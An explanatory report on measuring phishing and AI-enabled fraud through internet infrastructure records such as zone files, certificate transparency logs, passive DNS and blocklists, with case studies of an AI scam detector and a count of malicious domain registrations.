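# Measuring AI-enabled fraud through internet infrastructure records

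## Records left by a scam website

Infrastructure telemetry consists of the records that companies and public bodies produce when they name, certify, host, block or remove a website. Researchers use it to measure phishing, fraud in which a web page imitates a bank, a delivery firm or a public agency to collect passwords and card numbers. Fraudsters can hide their identities fairly easily, but they have more trouble hiding the site because victims' browsers must be able to find it.

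Officials and researchers now also want to know the extent of AI-enabled fraud, meaning fraud in which generative AI wrote, coded, translated or ran part of the scheme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, lists scams among the harms that are well documented as individual cases but poorly counted overall. Most of the evidence comes from incident databases, and people often keep quiet about AI-driven fraud out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. The report describes a wider "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data leave people exposed. Infrastructure records appeal to officials and researchers because registries and certificate issuers create them whether or not a victim complains.

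### From registration to takedown

In a hypothetical case, a fraudster buys a domain name at 09:00 UTC on a Monday from a registrar, a company that sells names to the public. The name combines a parcel carrier's brand with the word "redelivery" and ends in .top, which is a generic top-level domain (gTLD). A gTLD is an ending that a company operates under contract with ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. The registrar passes the order to the registry, the operator of .top, which adds the name to its master list. By Thursday afternoon the site has gone. Four types of record cover this period.

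| Type of record | Who holds it | Who can read it | First visible for the parcel site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration entry and zone file | Registrar and registry | Entry: anyone who knows the name. Zone file: approved users | Entry: Monday, soon after 09:00. Zone file: Tuesday, about 06:00 |
| Certificate log entry | Log operators | Anyone | Monday, soon after 09:20 |
| Hosting data | Hosting company and DNS-monitoring firms | Current address: anyone who knows the name. History: mostly paying customers | Current address: Monday, 09:30. History: from the first lookup that a sensor catches |
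| Blocklist and takedown records | Security providers, hosts, registrars and registries | Varies by provider | Blocklist: Wednesday, 08:00. Removal: Friday, about 06:00 |

A domain's registration entry lists its registrar, its creation date and its name servers, which direct browsers to the site. Anyone can look it up through the Registration Data Access Protocol (RDAP). On 28 January 2025, RDAP replaced the older WHOIS service as the definitive source of registration data for generic top-level domains such as .com (ICANN, 2025). Registrars typically redact the buyer's name and address, but police, security firms and others with a legitimate interest can request them. ICANN (2026) reported that a two-year pilot of a central request service drew more than 3,700 requests, of which 26 percent succeeded outright and 55 percent failed.

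An RDAP lookup works only for a domain name the researcher already knows. To find unknown names, researchers use the zone file, the registry's list of every active name under its ending. Under the rules in ICANN's *About Zone File Access* (2013), gTLD registries must supply this file at least daily, but country-code endings such as .de and .uk are exempt. According to ICANN's *What are zone data and zone files?*, collection begins at 00:00 UTC and takes up to six hours, after which registry-approved users can download the file. The parcel site therefore becomes visible to researchers at about 06:00 on Tuesday, 21 hours after the purchase.

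That is slow for this kind of crime. *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate et al., 2024) cites earlier research that found the average phishing campaign also lasted 21 hours, from its start to its last victim. If the fraudster had begun at once, an average campaign would have been over as the file came out. Some names never reach the file. Of the new names that Sommese and colleagues found by other means between November 2023 and January 2024, about 1 percent appeared and disappeared between two daily snapshots, and they regard that figure as a minimum.

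At 09:20 the fraudster obtains a TLS certificate, a digital document that lets a browser open an encrypted connection to a named site. The issuer enters it in a certificate log, a public, append-only list in a system called Certificate Transparency. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025), published by the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt, explains that older logs could take up to 24 hours to include a certificate they had accepted, and that newer logs do not allow this delay. Coverage is also widening. DigiCert (2026), another issuer, said it would log all its public certificates from 1 June 2026, citing a Google Chrome policy.

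Sommese and colleagues measured the time between a domain's registration and its appearance in certificate logs. Half of the names in their log-derived sample appeared within 45 minutes. The sample is incomplete, though, because the logs revealed only 42 percent of new gTLD names before the zone file did. The owners of the rest had not yet obtained a certificate.

The fraudster then puts pages on a server. The pages might come from a phishing kit, which is ready-made software for running phishing pages, often for rent, or from an AI website builder, which generates a working site from a text prompt and often hosts it. If the fraudster has bought a domain, the registration entry and the certificate can look identical in both cases, so neither can be used to identify AI-written pages.

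Once a scam website's domain is active, anyone who knows the name can look up its numerical address. Past lookups are harder to obtain. Passive DNS firms record the answers that pass their sensors, with dates and counts, and sell access to the archive. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) used one of these archives to study about 1.36 million domains that attackers had apparently registered for themselves. Eight of the ten addresses that hosted the most of these domains belonged to Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between visitors and a website's server. An investigator who looks up a domain behind Cloudflare finds Cloudflare's address and needs the company's help to find the server.

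Many fraudsters don't buy a domain and instead use a free hosting platform, a service that lets users publish pages under the platform's own domain. The registration record and server address then describe the platform. *PhiShark2026* (Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15,086 of the 33,387 phishing pages captured from two reporting feeds, or 45 percent, were on free hosting. For these pages, the researchers set aside the registration and server data and kept data from the page itself, such as its text and screenshot. The share could differ in other feeds, because feeds differ in what they collect. Even for phishing sites not on free hosting, the researchers could retrieve registration data in only 78 percent of cases, compared with 94 percent for ordinary sites.

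Researchers distinguish malicious domains, which are registered for abuse, from compromised domains, which are legitimate domains whose sites were hacked. A compromised domain's registration date is the day its legitimate owner registered it, perhaps years before the scam. Blocklists often mix the two kinds, according to *INFERMAL* (2025), a study of maliciously registered domains. Researchers therefore have to separate them before using registration dates to estimate when scams began.

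At 14:00 on Monday the fraudster sends out text messages, and ten minutes later somebody types in a card number. No infrastructure record captures that moment. Passive DNS comes nearest because it counts lookups, which Mashood and Nabeel use as a proxy for harm. In their data the median domain had 493 lookups and the busiest more than 2.1 billion. But some lookups come from people who are never defrauded, and others come from security scanners. The victim may complain to a bank or the police weeks later, or never. Before the messages went out, a stranger could have discovered the parcel site from only one public list, the certificate log.

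On Tuesday a recipient reports the message, and at 08:00 on Wednesday a security provider adds the domain name to its blocklist, a list of domains or addresses it judges harmful. Browsers and networks use blocklists to filter traffic. The best known is Google Safe Browsing, which is on by default in Chrome. Two days from registration to listing is quick. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) studied 690,502 phishing domains from seven lists and found a median of 16.3 days between registration and listing for malicious domains.

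Mashood and Nabeel instead measure the time from a domain's registration to its first appearance on VirusTotal, a service that pools the verdicts of many security companies. Their median is 60 days, with 7.4 percent of domains appearing within a day and 29.9 percent within a week. Their choice of domains probably explains some of the difference between the two studies. They include malware and other abuse, so long as at least five of VirusTotal's scanning engines flagged the domain. They also treat any domain under three years old as the attacker's own unless it is very popular, so a legitimate two-year-old shop that gets hacked lengthens the median. Both teams count from registration, so if a fraudster leaves a domain idle for a month, the measured delay grows by a month even though nobody was exposed to the scam during that time.

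Blocklists can add the shortest-lived domain names too late to matter. Sommese and colleagues confirmed 42,358 names that lasted less than a day. Blocklists eventually flagged 2,123 of them, but 2,006 of those only after the name was gone.

On Thursday at 16:00 the registrar suspends the parcel site's domain name and the registry drops it from the zone. This is a takedown, in which a host, registrar, registry or court removes a site or suspends its domain. The only public trace is that the name is missing from Friday's zone file. If the hosting company had deleted the page instead, the name would have stayed in the file and only the company would have had a record of the removal. The zone file also does not record why a name was removed. Two large registrars told Sommese and colleagues privately that very early deletions mostly follow abuse, account suspensions or card fraud, but gave no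 numbers.

### Three quantities behind one count

People cite counts of sites from these records to support claims about three different things: how much fraud there is, how much of it uses AI, and how much of it nobody would have committed without AI tools.

Suppose there are 1,000 scam sites in January and 1,500 in June. Fraudsters used AI to build 200 of the January sites, but all 1,000 would have existed without it. Three hypothetical histories fit the January and June totals equally well.

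| What happened between January and June | Sites in June | Built with AI | Exist because of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A registry halved its prices, and habits stayed the same | 1,500 | 300 (20%) | 0 |
| A registry halved its prices, and most fraudsters swapped templates for AI | 1,500 | 1,200 (80%) | 0 |
| Prices held steady, and an AI tool let newcomers open 500 sites | 1,500 | 700 (47%) | 500 |

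The highest share of AI use occurs in a history where AI added no sites. Price is the confound in this example because it changes the measure but is not the cause being studied. AI could also increase losses without increasing the number of sites, if it helped fraudsters hold more convincing conversations with people who reached their pages.

Even the first quantity is less certain than the table suggests, because nobody observes all the sites. If 2,000 sites existed in each month, and a blocklist caught half of them in January and three quarters in June, it would show the same rise from 1,000 to 1,500 with no change in fraud. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes a similar problem with cyberattacks, where more frequent attacks could reflect help from AI or simply better detection. It is more confident about phishing and deepfakes, judging AI "very likely" to have contributed to the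 recent increase because the work is clearly within AI's abilities and several sources report multiple actors using it. This is good evidence that some phishing uses AI, but it doesn't show what share does or how much of the increase would have happened anyway.

### Warning about a site and warning about a trend

Even an accurate measure can arrive too late to help, so economists and forecasters look for leading indicators, which reliably change before the outcome they are meant to forecast. A count of scam domains qualifies if it rises before losses do, does so repeatedly, since a single success may be luck, and gives few false alarms. Suppose that registrations of suspicious names jump eight times in three years, and that losses rise within six months of only two of those jumps. An official who acted on every jump would have been wrong six times.

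It is hard to test whether domain counts move before fraud losses, because loss figures are also delayed. Victims report late, and the FBI publishes its totals once a year. A domain count could move before the published losses and still lag behind the thefts. Formal statistical tests of whether one series leads another compare the dates in the data, which may be the dates of complaints rather than thefts.

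"Early warning" also has two meanings. Site-level warning concerns a single domain name, such as the parcel site's, and has to come hours or days before victims visit the site. It is for browser makers, banks and the impersonated carrier, who can act on one name at a time. Trend-level warning concerns fraud as a whole and would have to come months before losses rise, in time for a government to fund investigators or an AI company to tighten its safeguards.

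Blocking individual scam sites requires speed and a very low error rate. Sommese and colleagues found 6.8 million new domain names in certificate logs over three months, roughly 74,000 a day, most of them presumably harmless. A filter that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones would block about 700 legitimate sites a day.

When measuring a trend, mistakes about individual domain names matter much less, provided that the error rate stays constant. This requires using the same method and sources every month. A security company that improves its detector every week protects its customers better, but its monthly counts are no longer comparable. Even a consistent series can be hard to interpret. Of the malicious domains in Mashood and Nabeel's data, 444,027 first appeared on VirusTotal in January 2026, and no month from February to May exceeded 316,435. Attackers may have slowed down,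 VirusTotal's users may have submitted fewer names, or a registrar's discount may have ended, and five monthly totals are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

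## Finding phishing in certificate logs

The parcel site's certificate appeared in a public log more than four and a half hours before the first text message went out. This early warning is a side effect of the logs, which Google built to expose certificate issuers that cheat or make mistakes. An issuer that certifies a phishing site has usually done neither, because it correctly confirmed that the applicant controlled the domain.

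### How a certificate reaches a log

In July 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and created more than 500 fake certificates, according to *Our Story*, the Certificate Transparency project's own history. Cloudflare reports that attackers used one of them to impersonate Gmail to users in Iran. Any trusted issuer can certify any website, so a break-in at one issuer endangered every website. Site owners had no way to look up who had issued certificates in their names.

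Google opened the first public log in March 2013, and a technical standard followed in June. Logging became nearly compulsory in 2018, when Chrome began rejecting certificates issued after 30 April that year unless they complied with its logging policy. Apple set the same condition for certificates issued after 15 October.

According to the Certificate Transparency project's guide, a certificate issuer first checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking for a DNS record that contains a random value. It then creates a precertificate, which has all the contents of the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers refuse it. The final certificate has to carry proof of logging, so the issuer logs the precertificate first.

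The issuer sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp, a receipt that commits the log's operator to publishing the entry. The issuer puts the receipts into the final certificate and delivers it to the applicant. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) compares the rules of the main browsers. Chrome, Firefox and Safari require two receipts, or three if the certificate lasts more than 180 days. None of the browsers checks for itself that the log has published the entry, partly because the request would tell the log's operator which site the user was visiting. A dishonest operator could therefore issue a receipt and leave the certificate out, and a researcher reading that log would miss the site. A phisher would need an accomplice at a log company to exploit this, so it's a minor gap for anyone counting phishing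 sites.

Logs also suit measurement because researchers can rerun a count on past entries and expect the same data, which they can't assume of a blocklist that its owner edits. The log's operator combines a digital fingerprint of every entry into a single signed value, which would change if anyone altered or deleted an old entry. However, Aas announced that Let's Encrypt would shut down its older logs entirely on 28 February 2026, so work on earlier years depends on somebody having kept a copy.

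Reading a log in full has also been difficult. Aas reports that each six-month portion of the Let's Encrypt logs was 7 to 10 terabytes, and that readers trying to download everything sometimes overloaded the database. Operators responded by limiting download speeds, which slowed people looking for suspicious certificates. The newer logs store entries as plain files that are easy to copy.

Each log entry lists the domain names the certificate covers, its issuer and its validity dates. It contains nothing from the website itself, so a detector that reads only the log has to assess a site from these details. Volume is another difficulty, since logs received about 460,000 certificates an hour in 2024, according to *Gyokuro* (2026), a paper on checking privately whether a log contains a given certificate.

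### A detection pipeline, step by step

Early detectors worked from the certificate alone. In 2019 Fasllija, Enişer and Prünster built Phish-Hook, which used machine learning to score how likely a certificate was to belong to a phishing site. According to *A Login Page Transparency and Visual Similarity Based Zero Day Phishing Defense* (2025), Phish-Hook suffered from unbalanced data and depended heavily on complete and accurate logs. Such data is unbalanced because phishing certificates are rare compared with ordinary ones.

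*ReDence* (Kaur, Horáček and colleagues, 2026) uses the slower method of visiting the sites. Its two small AI models browse a website and judge whether it is a scam. The team, from Louisiana State University, ran the system on live certificate data from 1 to 28 October 2026.

ReDence took its data from Certstream, a service that relays certificate log entries as they appear, and processed 21.7 million domains over 28 days, or about 775,000 a day. Most were probably older sites renewing their certificates, or subdomains of those sites, although Kaur and colleagues describe them as newly registered domains. Two years earlier, Sommese and colleagues found only about 74,000 new names a day in the logs.

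The team kept only domains that returned a working website, dropping parked domains, which have no real site behind them. Fraudsters may obtain a certificate before the site is ready, so the team rechecked unresponsive domains for up to seven days. This left 552,809 sites, or 2.5 percent of the stream. The team could run 24 investigations at once, and a typical one took 43.8 seconds in the laboratory. At that rate, investigating the remaining sites would take about 12 days, compared with 15 months for all 21.7 million domains. The filter missed scam sites that opened after the seven-day recheck period.

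For each site, ReDence uses a model called the Investigator to plan what to check, read the pages and their images, fill in forms with invented details, and search the web to test the site's claims. One test case was a page with a valid Let's Encrypt certificate that offered a free backpack under the brand of an American sports retailer, whose name appeared only in the logo image. ReDence recognised the logo, detected that a countdown clock restarted when it ran out, and found that the names beside the positive customer comments did not link to anything. It then completed a survey and a prize game and reached a form asking for credit card details. An older AI detector that read only the page's text and code classified the site as harmless.

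The second model, the Decider, answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions during the investigation, then gives a verdict and picks a scam category from a list kept by the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. The investigation has a limit of 120 seconds and produces a report that links each conclusion to its evidence.

ReDence flagged 4,054 sites. The researchers examined all of them by hand and confirmed 4,042 as scams. They also checked a random sample of 2,000 of the 548,755 sites that ReDence had classified as benign and found one scam.

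Of the 4,042 confirmed sites, 934 (23%) were phishing in the usual sense, meaning they tried to steal login details or other credentials. The largest category was fake or dishonest shops, with 793 sites. There were also 473 investment scams and 367 job scams.

Kaur and colleagues also checked whether four widely used protection tools (Google Safe Browsing, Microsoft SmartScreen, Malwarebytes Browser Guard and Norton Safe Web) already recognised the sites. At least one of the four recognised 61.2 percent of the credential-phishing sites but only 17.4 percent of the others. This is the best evidence in the study that log data can give site-level warning, since the pipeline found most of the scams before the tools did. Google's coverage rose from 16.3 to 33.0 percent within a week, but the team had reported every site to Google and the other providers, so the increase doesn't show how quickly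 the tools would have recognised the sites without those reports.

The deployment helps measure only one of the three quantities, the amount of fraud. ReDence uses AI to find scams, but it does not check whether a scammer used AI to write the page.

### Why rare scams make detection hard

The 4,042 confirmed scams are 0.73 percent of the 552,809 accessible sites, or about one in 137. This base rate determines how far anyone can trust an alert.

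The sample of passed sites allows a rough correction for scams that ReDence missed. One miss in 2,000, scaled up to 548,755 sites, implies about 274 missed scams, in which case ReDence would have caught 94 percent of the scams among the sites it checked. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on a single miss. The 95 percent confidence interval for one miss in 2,000 runs from roughly 0.001 to 0.28 percent, or from 7 to about 1,500 missed scams. At the upper end, ReDence would have caught only 73 percent.

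The interval also assumes that the people checking the sample made no mistakes, but scam sites can fool experts. In a separate test of ReDence's reports, two experienced analysts had up to two minutes for each site. They agreed on the right verdict for only 37 of 60 scam sites and judged 10 harmless. If the people who checked the 2,000 sites also judged even a few scam sites harmless, the true number of misses is higher than the sample suggests.

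Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90 percent of scams (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless sites (its false positive rate). If it had examined the same 552,809 sites, and the 4,042 confirmed scams were the only ones among them, it would have caught 3,638 scams. It would also have flagged 5,488 of the 548,767 harmless sites, so only 40 percent of its 9,126 alerts would have been correct. For 90 percent of alerts to be correct at the same sensitivity, the false positive rate would need to be about 0.07 percent, or one harmless site in 1,360.

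The problem grows when the detector cannot visit the sites first. If it judged all 21.7 million domains by name alone, and the same 4,042 were the only scams, it would raise about 217,000 false alarms, and fewer than 2 percent of its alerts would be correct.

Laboratory results often hide this because researchers test on collections with similar numbers of scams and legitimate sites. On an evenly split collection, 99 percent of the hypothetical detector's alerts would be right. Kaur and colleagues tested ReDence on 1,551 scams and 1,500 legitimate sites. It missed 31 scams (2 percent) and wrongly flagged 47 legitimate sites (3.1 percent). The table applies those error rates to the October stream and compares the results with what the team reported.

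| Detector, on the same 552,809 sites | Scams caught | False alarms | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical: 90% sensitivity, 1% false positives | 3,638 | 5,488 | 40% |
| ReDence at its laboratory error rates | 3,961 | 17,195 | 19% |
| ReDence as reported in October | 4,042 | 12 | 99.7% |

ReDence's false positive rate was about 1,400 times lower in the field than in the laboratory, as the last two rows show. Part of the reason must be that the laboratory test was harder. The team had picked legitimate shops, lenders and prize draws that resembled the scams, and most ordinary websites look nothing like a scam. Even so, if only one in twenty harmless sites in the field had resembled the laboratory ones, the laboratory rate would have produced about 860 false alarms, not 12. The reviewers may also have agreed with the tool too readily, which is easy to do when a new shop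 has no customer reviews. Such shops were the largest group of false alarms in the laboratory.

Twenty-six domain and hosting companies confirmed that ReDence's reports had contributed to taking down 583 sites, and the four protection services credited the reports for 412 sites. Most of the 4,042 sites have no such outside confirmation and depend on the team's own judgement. The total is still useful as an estimate of scale, but another group would need to recheck a sample of the flagged sites before anybody relied on the 99.7 percent.

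### What certificates reveal in Denmark

Visiting half a million sites takes a lot of resources, so it would help to be able to detect phishing from the certificate or domain name. In *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains*, Pelekoudas, Bolis and colleagues (2026) from Aalborg University looked for signs of phishing in both for domains under .dk, Denmark's country-code ending. They worked with the .dk registry, Punktum dk, which supplied its full list of domains.

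The researchers compared three groups of domains: 762 that a blocklist had reported for phishing since the start of 2024; 1,260 popular domains from Tranco, a public ranking of the million most visited sites; and 2,000 "unpopular" domains that appeared on neither list, which they presumed to be mostly harmless. They then looked up the domains' certificates in Netlas, a commercial search engine for internet data that keeps its own collection and does not query the logs live. Netlas returned certificates for 1,110 of the popular domains and 825 of the unpopular ones, but only 270 of the phishing domains, so the certificate results cover about a third of the phishing domains.

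| Feature | Phishing | Popular | Unpopular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main issuers | Let's Encrypt and Google: 87.4% | Let's Encrypt and Google: 74.6% | Let's Encrypt alone: 87.6% |
| Median certificate lifetime | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Mean certificate lifetime | 109 days | 179 days | 108 days |
| Mean number of names on a certificate | 0.80 | 3.01 | 0.99 |
| Registrant in Denmark | About 82% | About 92% | About 90% |

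Phishing domains differed from popular domains in several ways but resembled unpopular ones on almost every measure. Popular domains more often had year-long certificates, and their certificates had fewer blank fields and covered more names, which were also more similar to one another. About 20 percent of phishing domains contained a hyphen, compared with about 5 percent of popular domains. When Pelekoudas and colleagues tested how similar the names on each certificate were, they found a statistically significant difference between phishing and popular domains but not between phishing and unpopular domains. They concluded that no single feature was a reliable sign of phishing.

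The weak signs are even less useful when scams are rare. Suppose a rule that flags every domain with a hyphen catches 20 percent of scams and flags 5 percent of harmless sites. At the 0.73 percent base rate from the ReDence deployment, about 3 percent of its alerts would be correct. The real figure would be lower, because unpopular domains, which make up most of any national namespace, also tend to have more hyphens than popular ones.

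The phishing domains may look ordinary because many were hacked sites belonging to real Danish businesses and individuals. The researchers sorted the 762 names by the kind of organisation each suggested and found 140 local businesses, 63 personal websites and 61 in hospitality and wellness, but only 25 in finance and 14 in logistics. They read this as evidence that phishers choose to impersonate particular sectors. Hacking is a simpler explanation, because few phishers have much to gain from imitating a hairdresser or a personal blog, and banks and parcel firms are more familiar targets. It would also explain why four in five domains had Danish registrants. The researchers did not separate hacked sites from domains registered for abuse, and a hacked site's name and certificate describe the victim.

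The study tested features one at a time, so it doesn't show whether combining them would work better. Pelekoudas and colleagues cite a 2022 detector by AlSabah and colleagues that combined certificate log data with passive DNS, using the timing of certificates and changes in a site's server addresses. These patterns may be more useful for detection than the certificate's contents, which the issuer's software fills in much the same way for everyone.

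### Why certificate totals are a poor count of sites

Counting certificates instead of domains would also be misleading in the Danish data. The 825 unpopular domains with certificates had 15,212 between them, or about 18 each, while the 1,110 popular domains had only 8,934, or about 8 each. A researcher who counted certificates would wrongly conclude that there were more unpopular sites than popular ones. Pelekoudas and colleagues avoided this by keeping one certificate for each domain.

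Log entries are a less direct measure of sites than certificates are. An issuer sends each precertificate to several logs, and some certificates enter the logs a second time in their final form. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, a post on a public discussion list in April 2026, warns that such duplicate postings distort the growth rates of logs. For example, a live Cloudflare dashboard has shown one of the company's logs growing by 610,214 entries an hour, while *Gyokuro* gives a figure of 460,000 certificates an hour for 2024. The gap is not evidence of growth, because the first figure counts entries in a single log and the second counts certificates submitted.

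Renewal is the more serious problem for measuring trends, because the renewal rate is about to change. A site needs a new certificate each time the old one approaches expiry. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate issuers and browser makers set common rules, approved a timetable for shortening certificate lifetimes. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 issuers voted in favour, none against and five abstained, and that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all supported the change. The sponsors argued that the facts in a certificate become less reliable with age, and that systems for cancelling bad certificates early do not work well enough.

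According to DigiCert's *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity*, the maximum lifetime of a TLS certificate fell from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026. It falls to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 on 15 March 2029. DigiCert keeps its own limit one day below each maximum and makes each change slightly early, so its limit has been 199 days since 24 February 2026 and will be 99 from 1 March 2027.

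Let's Encrypt matters more here, given its share of the Danish certificates, and it is shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the rules require. The vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days in July 2026 (Let's Encrypt, *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*). Its default will drop to 64 days on 10 February 2027 (Let's Encrypt, *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027*, 2026) and to 45 days on 16 February 2028 (Let's Encrypt, *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*). Subscribers can already choose 45-day or 6-day certificates. Let's Encrypt advises sites to renew about two thirds of the way through a certificate's life. The table applies that advice to 1,000 sites that do nothing except stay online.

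| Default lifetime | Certificates issued | Renewal every | Certificates a year for 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Before 10 February 2027 | 60 days | About 6,100 |
| 64 days | From 10 February 2027 | About 43 days | About 8,600 |
| 45 days | From 16 February 2028 | 30 days | About 12,200 |

Shorter certificate lifetimes double the annual number of certificates issued, even with no new sites. The first extra renewals should appear in late March 2027, when certificates from the first day of the 64-day default reach two thirds of their life. An analyst who counts certificates for names containing a bank's brand could therefore see a steep rise over 2027 and 2028 because the bank's own subdomains, its fan pages and its critics' sites are all renewing more often. AI tools for building websites will probably have spread over the same period, so the rise could be wrongly attributed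 to them.

Short-lived scam sites distort the measurement in the opposite direction. A phishing site that lasts two weeks needs one certificate under any of these timetables. If 1,000 sites operate all year and 1,200 short-lived scam sites appear during it, the scam sites account for about 16 percent of the year's certificates when renewal is every 60 days, but 9 percent when it is every 30 days. An official tracking that percentage would think fraud had nearly halved, although the number of scam sites had not changed.

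The same effect would distort a repeat of the ReDence deployment. In any 28 days, about 47 percent of sites that renew their certificates every 60 days will appear in the logs, compared with about 93 percent of those that renew every 30. If most of the accessible sites in October 2026 were established sites renewing their certificates, a rerun in late 2028 could include almost twice as many harmless sites for the same number of scams. The base rate of scams would fall to about 0.37 percent, and the share of the hypothetical detector's alerts that are correct would drop from 40 to about 25 percent.

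Researchers can avoid much of this by counting each domain once, on the day it first appears in any log, and checking its registration date to confirm it is new. Sommese and colleagues counted only new domains, so renewals do not inflate their figure. Such a count would still miss hacked sites, whose domains are old, and pages on free hosting platforms, where one shared or wildcard certificate can cover many users' sites.

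## Interisle's count of malicious domain registrations

Counting each domain once, in the year it was registered, avoids the distortion that certificate renewals cause. Interisle, a consulting group that studies the misuse of domain names, did this for every gTLD domain created in 2025. *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (Interisle, 2026) estimates that malicious actors bought between 10 and 20 percent of them. The lower figure comes from a count of domains on blocklists, and the upper one is a projection from that count.

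### From 8.5 million domains to 16.8 million

Registries reported 84,961,989 new gTLD domains to ICANN for 2025. By 18 May 2026, 8,496,811 of them (10.0 percent) had appeared on at least one blocklist that Interisle collects, or on a published list of domains from a known criminal campaign. Interisle counts each domain once, even if it appears on several lists, and still counts it if a list's owner later removes it.

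The 10 percent was bound to rise because the lists were still adding domains created that year. In Interisle's monthly figures, the lists included 12.2 percent of the domains created in January 2025 but only 7.1 percent of those created in December. The January domains had had 16 months to be listed and some of the December domains less than five, so the drop does not necessarily mean that malicious registrations became less common. Any chart of listed domains by month of registration will show a similar dip in the most recent months.

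Blocklists add some domains late, partly because some criminals leave domains idle before using them. To allow for this, Interisle looked at the previous year's domains. Between June and December 2025, blocklists added 2.32 million domains created in 2024. If the same number of 2025 domains were listed late, the 2025 total would reach 10.8 million, but Interisle chose a more cautious 10.1 million. It then added an estimate of criminals' domains that were never listed, using ICANN researchers' ratio of two unlisted domains for every three listed.

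| Step | Domains added | Running total | Share of 2025 registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed by 18 May 2026 | 8.5 million | 8.5 million | 10.0% |
| Listings expected by the end of 2026 | 1.6 million | 10.1 million | 11.9% |
| Two unlisted domains for every three listed | 6.7 million | 16.8 million | 19.8% |

Almost half of the 16.8 million are therefore domains that no blocklist had named, and most of those were added by applying the ratio. Interisle notes that Infoblox, which sells filtering of domain lookups, classed 25.1 percent of the 100.8 million new domains it observed in 2025 as malicious or suspicious. This is weak support, because "suspicious" is a lower standard than "malicious" and Infoblox has a commercial reason to apply it broadly.

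### Telling malicious domains from hacked ones

Interisle tries to exclude legitimate domains whose sites criminals have hacked. It treats a domain as malicious if it appeared on a blocklist within 90 days of registration, because few sites that new have been online long enough to be hacked. It also searches names for suspicious strings, such as "login", a bank's brand or a misspelling of either, and looks for signs that one party controls many domains, such as sequentially numbered names with the same registrar and name servers. By these tests, about 98 percent of the blocklisted 2025 domains were malicious.

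The percentage is high partly because nobody had owned a domain in the sample for more than about 16 months, which leaves out most established businesses. A later Interisle study included listed domains of any age and put the malicious share at 68 percent, according to *Neue gTLDs stellen 15 Prozent der Domains*, an article in the German newsletter Domain Brief.

The 90-day test separates criminals' domains from hacked ones, but it relies on the blocklist being right. If a list wrongly includes a new shop's domain in the second month after registration, the test counts it as a malicious registration. Interisle says it chose lists with very low false-positive rates and a way for owners to appeal, but it gives no error rate for its count of 8.5 million.

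### Where criminals bought the domains

Five registrars (Dynadot, Gname, NameCheap, NameSilo and GoDaddy) sold half of the malicious domains. The table, which uses listings up to 30 April 2026, shows why Interisle reports both totals and rates.

| Domain ending or registrar | New domains, 2025 | Listed and malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 39,469,949 | 1,927,917 | 4.9% |
| .top | 5,193,483 | 1,793,822 | 34.6% |
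| .bond | 1,701,566 | 514,197 | 30.2% |
| .xyz | 7,236,034 | 275,896 | 3.8% |
| .locker | 22,201 | 16,192 | 72.9% |
| Dynadot | 4,900,809 | 1,029,018 | 21.0% |
| Gname | 2,481,620 | 997,771 | 40.2% |
| GoDaddy | 12,369,981 | 586,799 | 4.7% |
| NICENIC | 180,404 | 157,970 | 87.6% |

The .com ending has the most malicious domains because it is the largest. It accounted for 46 percent of all new gTLD domains and about 23 percent of the malicious ones, while .top accounted for 6 percent and about 22 percent. In a small ending, a few customers can determine the rate of malicious registrations. Interisle found one set of 10,848 listed domains at a single registrar, and two buyers on that scale would have accounted for all of .locker's new domains that year.

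Renewal rates give some support that does not depend on blocklists. Owners renewed only 0.5 percent of the .bond domains due for renewal in 2025, compared with 67 percent across all gTLDs. Criminals rarely renew, so a very low rate is consistent with heavy abuse, but it is also consistent with speculators buying cheap names and dropping them when the introductory price ends.

Interisle suspects that some registrars and registries profit from criminal customers, or tolerate them because screening would cost more. Its evidence is indirect. If criminals mostly paid with stolen cards, registrars would lose money and delete many domains during the short period when registries give refunds. Deletions in that period are well below the level at which ICANN penalises registrars, so Interisle infers that many criminals pay with real money.

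### How ICANN's researchers find batches

The two-for-three ratio comes from *Detecting Malicious Domain Registration Batches* (2025), a study of cases where one buyer registers many domains together. Cheadle, Gañán and colleagues examined 16.6 million gTLD domains created between January and March 2025. They could not see who had bought the domains, so they inferred batches from each domain's registrar, name servers and creation time.

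They first grouped domains that had the same registrar and the same name servers. Within each group, a clustering algorithm linked domains created no more than five seconds apart into batches. A batch can last for several minutes as long as no gap in it exceeds five seconds. For example, if a fraudster's script registers 40 names at three-second intervals, the algorithm finds one batch of 40, but it normally finds none if the script waits six seconds between names.

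This step put 42 percent of all new domains into batches, but some batches were coincidences, since a busy registrar can sell names to unrelated customers within the same few seconds. One registrar, Realtime Register, checked a sample against its account records, and the researchers found no false batches among those with ten or more domains, so they discarded anything smaller. They also discarded batches of more than 1,000, because some contained unrelated names, possibly from resellers passing on orders together. They kept the remaining batches only if the names resembled one another or had unusual lengths or proportions of digits and hyphens. This left 2.7 million domains, or 16 percent of the total.

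Criminals' domains were more likely than average to be in these batches, which held 24.2 percent of the domains on phishing lists and 45.7 percent of those on spam lists. Even so, about three quarters of the domains in the filtered batches were on no list. At some registrars, more than half of the new domains arrived in batches and fewer than 1 percent were on a list. At one such registrar, the researchers found many short-lived Chinese-language shops, which may have been fake shops that the lists do not cover.

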